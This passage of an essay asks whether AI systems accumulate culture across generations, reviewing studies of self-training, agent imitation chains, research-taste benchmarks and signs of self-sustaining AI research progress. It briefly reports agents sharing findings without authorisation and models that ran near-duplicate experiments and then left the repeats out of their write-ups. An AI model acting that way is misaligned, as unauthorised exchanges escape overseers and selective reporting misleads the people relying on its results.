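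He concludes that hominins probably crossed thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past". He concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. Experiments on machines are a more direct test, because researchers can control what each generation inherits.

### How AI systems pass on what they learn

People sustain their culture by copying, teaching, keeping records and learning throughout their lives. AI has a counterpart to each of these.

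| In human culture | Counterpart in AI | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring a skill from someone | Copying a model's weights (its trained parameters) | Exact and cheap |
| Teaching | Training one model on another's output | Common and effective |
| Notes, libraries and tools | Shared files, memory and code | Common, but summaries lose a lot |
| Learning throughout life | Lasting changes to a model after its release | Weak |

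Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could make thousands of telepathic copies of Einstein. Developers can now make thousands of copies of a model, but what one copy works out stays in its own conversation unless something records it. The copies start out identical, so any progress has to come from what they do differently afterwards. During training, developers pool what many copies learn from different text by combining the adjustments from all of them. They don't routinely do this with what the copies work out in use.

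Teaching works well between models. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a smaller model. The smaller model solved 47 percent of the problems from a hard American mathematics contest when trained by trial and error, and 72.6 percent when trained on solutions that R1 had written. R1 is a far larger model, so this doesn't show that models can surpass the ones they learn from.

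Shared code may be the best record that AI systems leave each other, because the next agent (an AI system that takes actions towards a goal) can run it and see whether it works. Agents also carry lessons forward in written notes. These notes partly make up for the lack of lasting learning, a waste that Pope's argument about the human jump does not cover. Their value depends on how much of what an agent learned they record.

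### Models trained on their own output

If AI systems are to build on each other's work over many generations, later models must learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that this can degrade the models' output. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had written, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

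When each AI model learns from the previous model's writing, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some fact, and each model writes a thousand documents to train the next. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Once the fact is missing, later models can't recover it from their training data. A small society can lose a craft in the same way if only one or two people practise it.

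The decline was much milder when the team kept 10 percent of the original text in each generation's training data. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and his colleagues showed that the damage comes mainly from discarding old data. In a simple statistical model that can be solved exactly, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If each new dataset is added to the earlier ones instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value.

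Preserving the original data limits the damage but does not add knowledge. Adding knowledge requires separating good output from bad before the next model learns from it. Software can do this for a formal proof but not for an essay on economic policy, where a model trained on its own errors may only become more confident in them.

### Agents that outdid their demonstrators

The first experiments in this line of research used agents that moved through simulated worlds and learned from rewards. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) placed an agent among coloured spheres that it had to visit in a certain order. The agent had a one-in-three chance of guessing an acceptable order with four spheres, but only one in twelve with five. It lost a point for a wrong guess. For part of the training, an expert that already knew the order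 moved through the same world.

The team measured transmission by comparing the agent's score alone with its scores when the expert stayed throughout and when the expert left halfway. An agent that only follows the expert gets the full benefit in the first case and half of it in the second, for an average of 0.75. An agent that remembers the route after the expert leaves gets close to 1, and one that ignores the expert gets 0.

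In the simplest version of the task, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move around, then to follow the expert, and then to remember the route, as its transmission score rose to 0.75 and then towards 1. In the fourth phase, the transmission score fell towards 0 while the agent's points kept rising, because it had learned to find the order for itself by experiment. Agents that never saw an expert learned only to avoid the spheres.

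Social learning therefore came first and made individual learning possible. In the cultural brain model, by contrast, individual learning came first, because social learners needed ancestors who had worked things out alone. The trained agent needed no such ancestors, because people had programmed the expert it learned from. The agent became more efficient than the expert, but mainly because the expert always passed through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge would have been enough.

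Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such gains could build up in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. Each generation started from scratch and could watch the best agent of the previous one, at first all the time, then less and less until it acted alone. The tasks were guessing a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order on a small grid, and finding a short route between cities. To succeed, the chain of generations had to beat a single agent that learned for as long as all of them combined.

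On the digit task, agents that had watched just one earlier generation outperformed a single agent that trained for as long as five generations. Some of this advantage came from starting fresh, since the single agent got stuck early on and resetting part of its network also helped. Combining resets with watching an earlier generation worked better than either alone.

In a version where the network's weights stayed fixed and agents learned only within a session, the agents needed imperfect demonstrators during training. If the demonstrators were too accurate, agents relied on them and explored too little, and if they were too random, agents never learned to watch them. This fits Henrich's point that perfect copying brings no progress. But the experimenters chose which agent the next generation would watch, and the tasks had a clear score. Without that help, AI systems would have to work out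 for themselves which of their work was best.

### Chains of language models

Language models can pass on far more than a route, but they also lose a lot. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent a 195-word news article about library renovations through chains of 100 model calls, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. Of the 26 facts and other details the researchers tracked, an average of 8.8 reached the end across 100 runs.

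Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled at about nine details. A constant rate of loss would have left about 21 details after 20 steps, so a single fidelity rate can't describe these chains, in which some details pass almost perfectly and others vanish at once. Names and places tended to survive, while quotations, evidence and expressions of doubt disappeared. That would be a serious flaw in a scientific culture, because later readers would get the claims without the reasons for them. People who read text from the end of such chains found it more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

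The instruction to share only "the important parts" encouraged some of this loss. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns of the opposite problem, that experiments may overstate how faithfully models pass on information when they tell the models to relay a message as accurately as possible. Neither kind of experiment shows what agents would do if they needed the information themselves.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) gave agents a reason to need information from others by building 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must work out which lamps show the correct dial settings and in what order to press the buttons. A weak model reached the goal in 0.6 percent of attempts without help, and in 95.8 percent when given a note of at most 300 characters stating the rules. It was therefore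 possible to write a good note for every world.

Liu then compared one agent that made eight attempts and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that made one attempt each. Each agent in the chain received a 300-character note from the one before and wrote a new note for the next. All six models he tested learned less in the chain, and after eight attempts a chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. The chain lost between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained from remembering its full history.

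Further versions of the chain showed that most of the loss came from summarising summaries, much as the damage in self-training came from discarding the original data. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts, the chain did as well as the single agent. When each agent received only a note, but the note's writer could consult the complete record, the chain recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. For one OpenAI model, these notes contained 47 percent of a world's rules, while ordinary notes contained 24 percent.

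The loss was largest where a rule became clear only after several attempts. There was no loss where a model learned the rules within two attempts or never learned them. A stronger model has the same problem in harder worlds. This matters for research, which mostly takes place at the limit of the researcher's ability. A simple remedy is to keep the whole record and rewrite each summary from it, but each generation then has a longer record to read.

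Populations of AI agents show some signs of accumulating culture. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language models that had to work together invented new languages, and some of these passed to agents that could not have constructed them alone. Bumblebees and chimpanzees have also learned things from others that they could not have worked out alone, without building a civilisation. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents extended each other's creations and formed institutions. This happened only when scarcity, limits on what each agent could do and lasting shared objects reinforced one another. Making the agents more capable was not enough. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that agents had exchanged findings without authorisation.

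### Does AI improve on what it inherits?

A culture accumulates only if its members add something worth keeping. AI systems have clearly done this in mathematics, and later systems can learn from their proofs. AI research is more revealing about a possible threshold, because improvements there could make the next generation of researchers better.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. The model being tested planned experiments on one of eight AI research problems, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100 AI chip. Twenty-four recruited experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each problem served as the standard.

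Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score in half the computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of salaries. But the problems came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two earlier models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance.

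They also had a model sort 540 submissions by originality. Some followed known recipes, some combined published methods and some altered a method, but none contained a part that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent followed known recipes, 72 percent combined published methods and 8 percent altered one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, and a culture can make a lot of progress by combining the methods it already has.

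*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that did require invention. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each and asked them for a new way to improve a trained model. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for slower training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

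This comparison is harsh because the human method had already succeeded, and many capable researchers would also fail to match a chosen paper on demand. But the models had trouble reproducing a known method as well as inventing a new one. Newer models that already knew the method still fell short of the original result. One rebuilt part of the method from memory, and another started to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

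The models were also poor at selecting methods. Both of the original models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. If results vary at random around a method's true level, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above that level. The models' reasoning showed that they understood this, yet one write-up barely mentioned the repeats and the other left them out. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a milder version of the problem. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. If agents trusted each other's reports, such false improvements could accumulate as easily as real ones.

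Models are also weaker than people at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Fable 5 matched those preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 model proposals with what research communities later published. Models were better at finding the directions that people pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. Agreement with other researchers is an imperfect standard, though, because the community may have missed an excellent idea.

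Together, the results suggest that AI can improve what it inherits when something outside the model reliably scores the work. When the model has to judge its own work, people still need to check what enters the record. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and warns that most tests cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

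### How a threshold would show in the data

The quantity to watch is the number of further improvements each improvement leads to when computing power and human help stay constant. We can call this number *k*, as in the nuclear reaction. A chain of improvements started by a person's idea eventually dies out if *k* is below 1, but can continue without any more ideas from people if *k* is above 1.

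| Measurement | Steady growth | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of successive generations on a fixed budget | Shrink until results level off | Stay the same size or grow |
| Progress after people stop contributing ideas | Soon fades | Continues |
| Progress compared with spending on chips and staff | Follows the earlier relationship | Pulls away from it and stays ahead |

Some of these signs would be gradual. If *k* rose gradually, each human idea would lead to more and more progress before the threshold, which would give some warning. None of the experiments on chains of agents can show whether *k* is above 1 in real research. In Liu's worlds, for instance, the top score is five marks, so even a perfect culture would level off there.

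In *TasteVal*, the quality of the leading models' final results, regardless of how much computing time they used, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break. The models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, so someone looking only at efficiency could easily mistake this change for a threshold.

Part of the explanation may be that the experts' progress slows over time. Suppose an expert reaches half of their final score in 4 hours, three-quarters in 12 and all of it in 40. A model that works for 40 hours is then one-tenth as efficient as the expert if it reaches half the expert's score, three-tenths as efficient if it reaches three-quarters, and equally efficient if it matches the expert. Raising the score by a half triples the model's efficiency, and raising it by another third more than triples it again,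 so steady improvement in results can look like acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn measured many of the models by comparing them with other models, so this may not explain the whole break.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's probability that better research judgement alone would cause runaway acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in large, messy projects as in their small ones.

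Researchers can also look for the feedback directly by measuring how much each new model speeds up the people who build the next one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a training program run faster. Those who used Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If work of this kind made up half of AI research and the rest went no faster, research as a whole would speed up by only about 1.3 times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so the evidence could become less clear as the feedback grows stronger.
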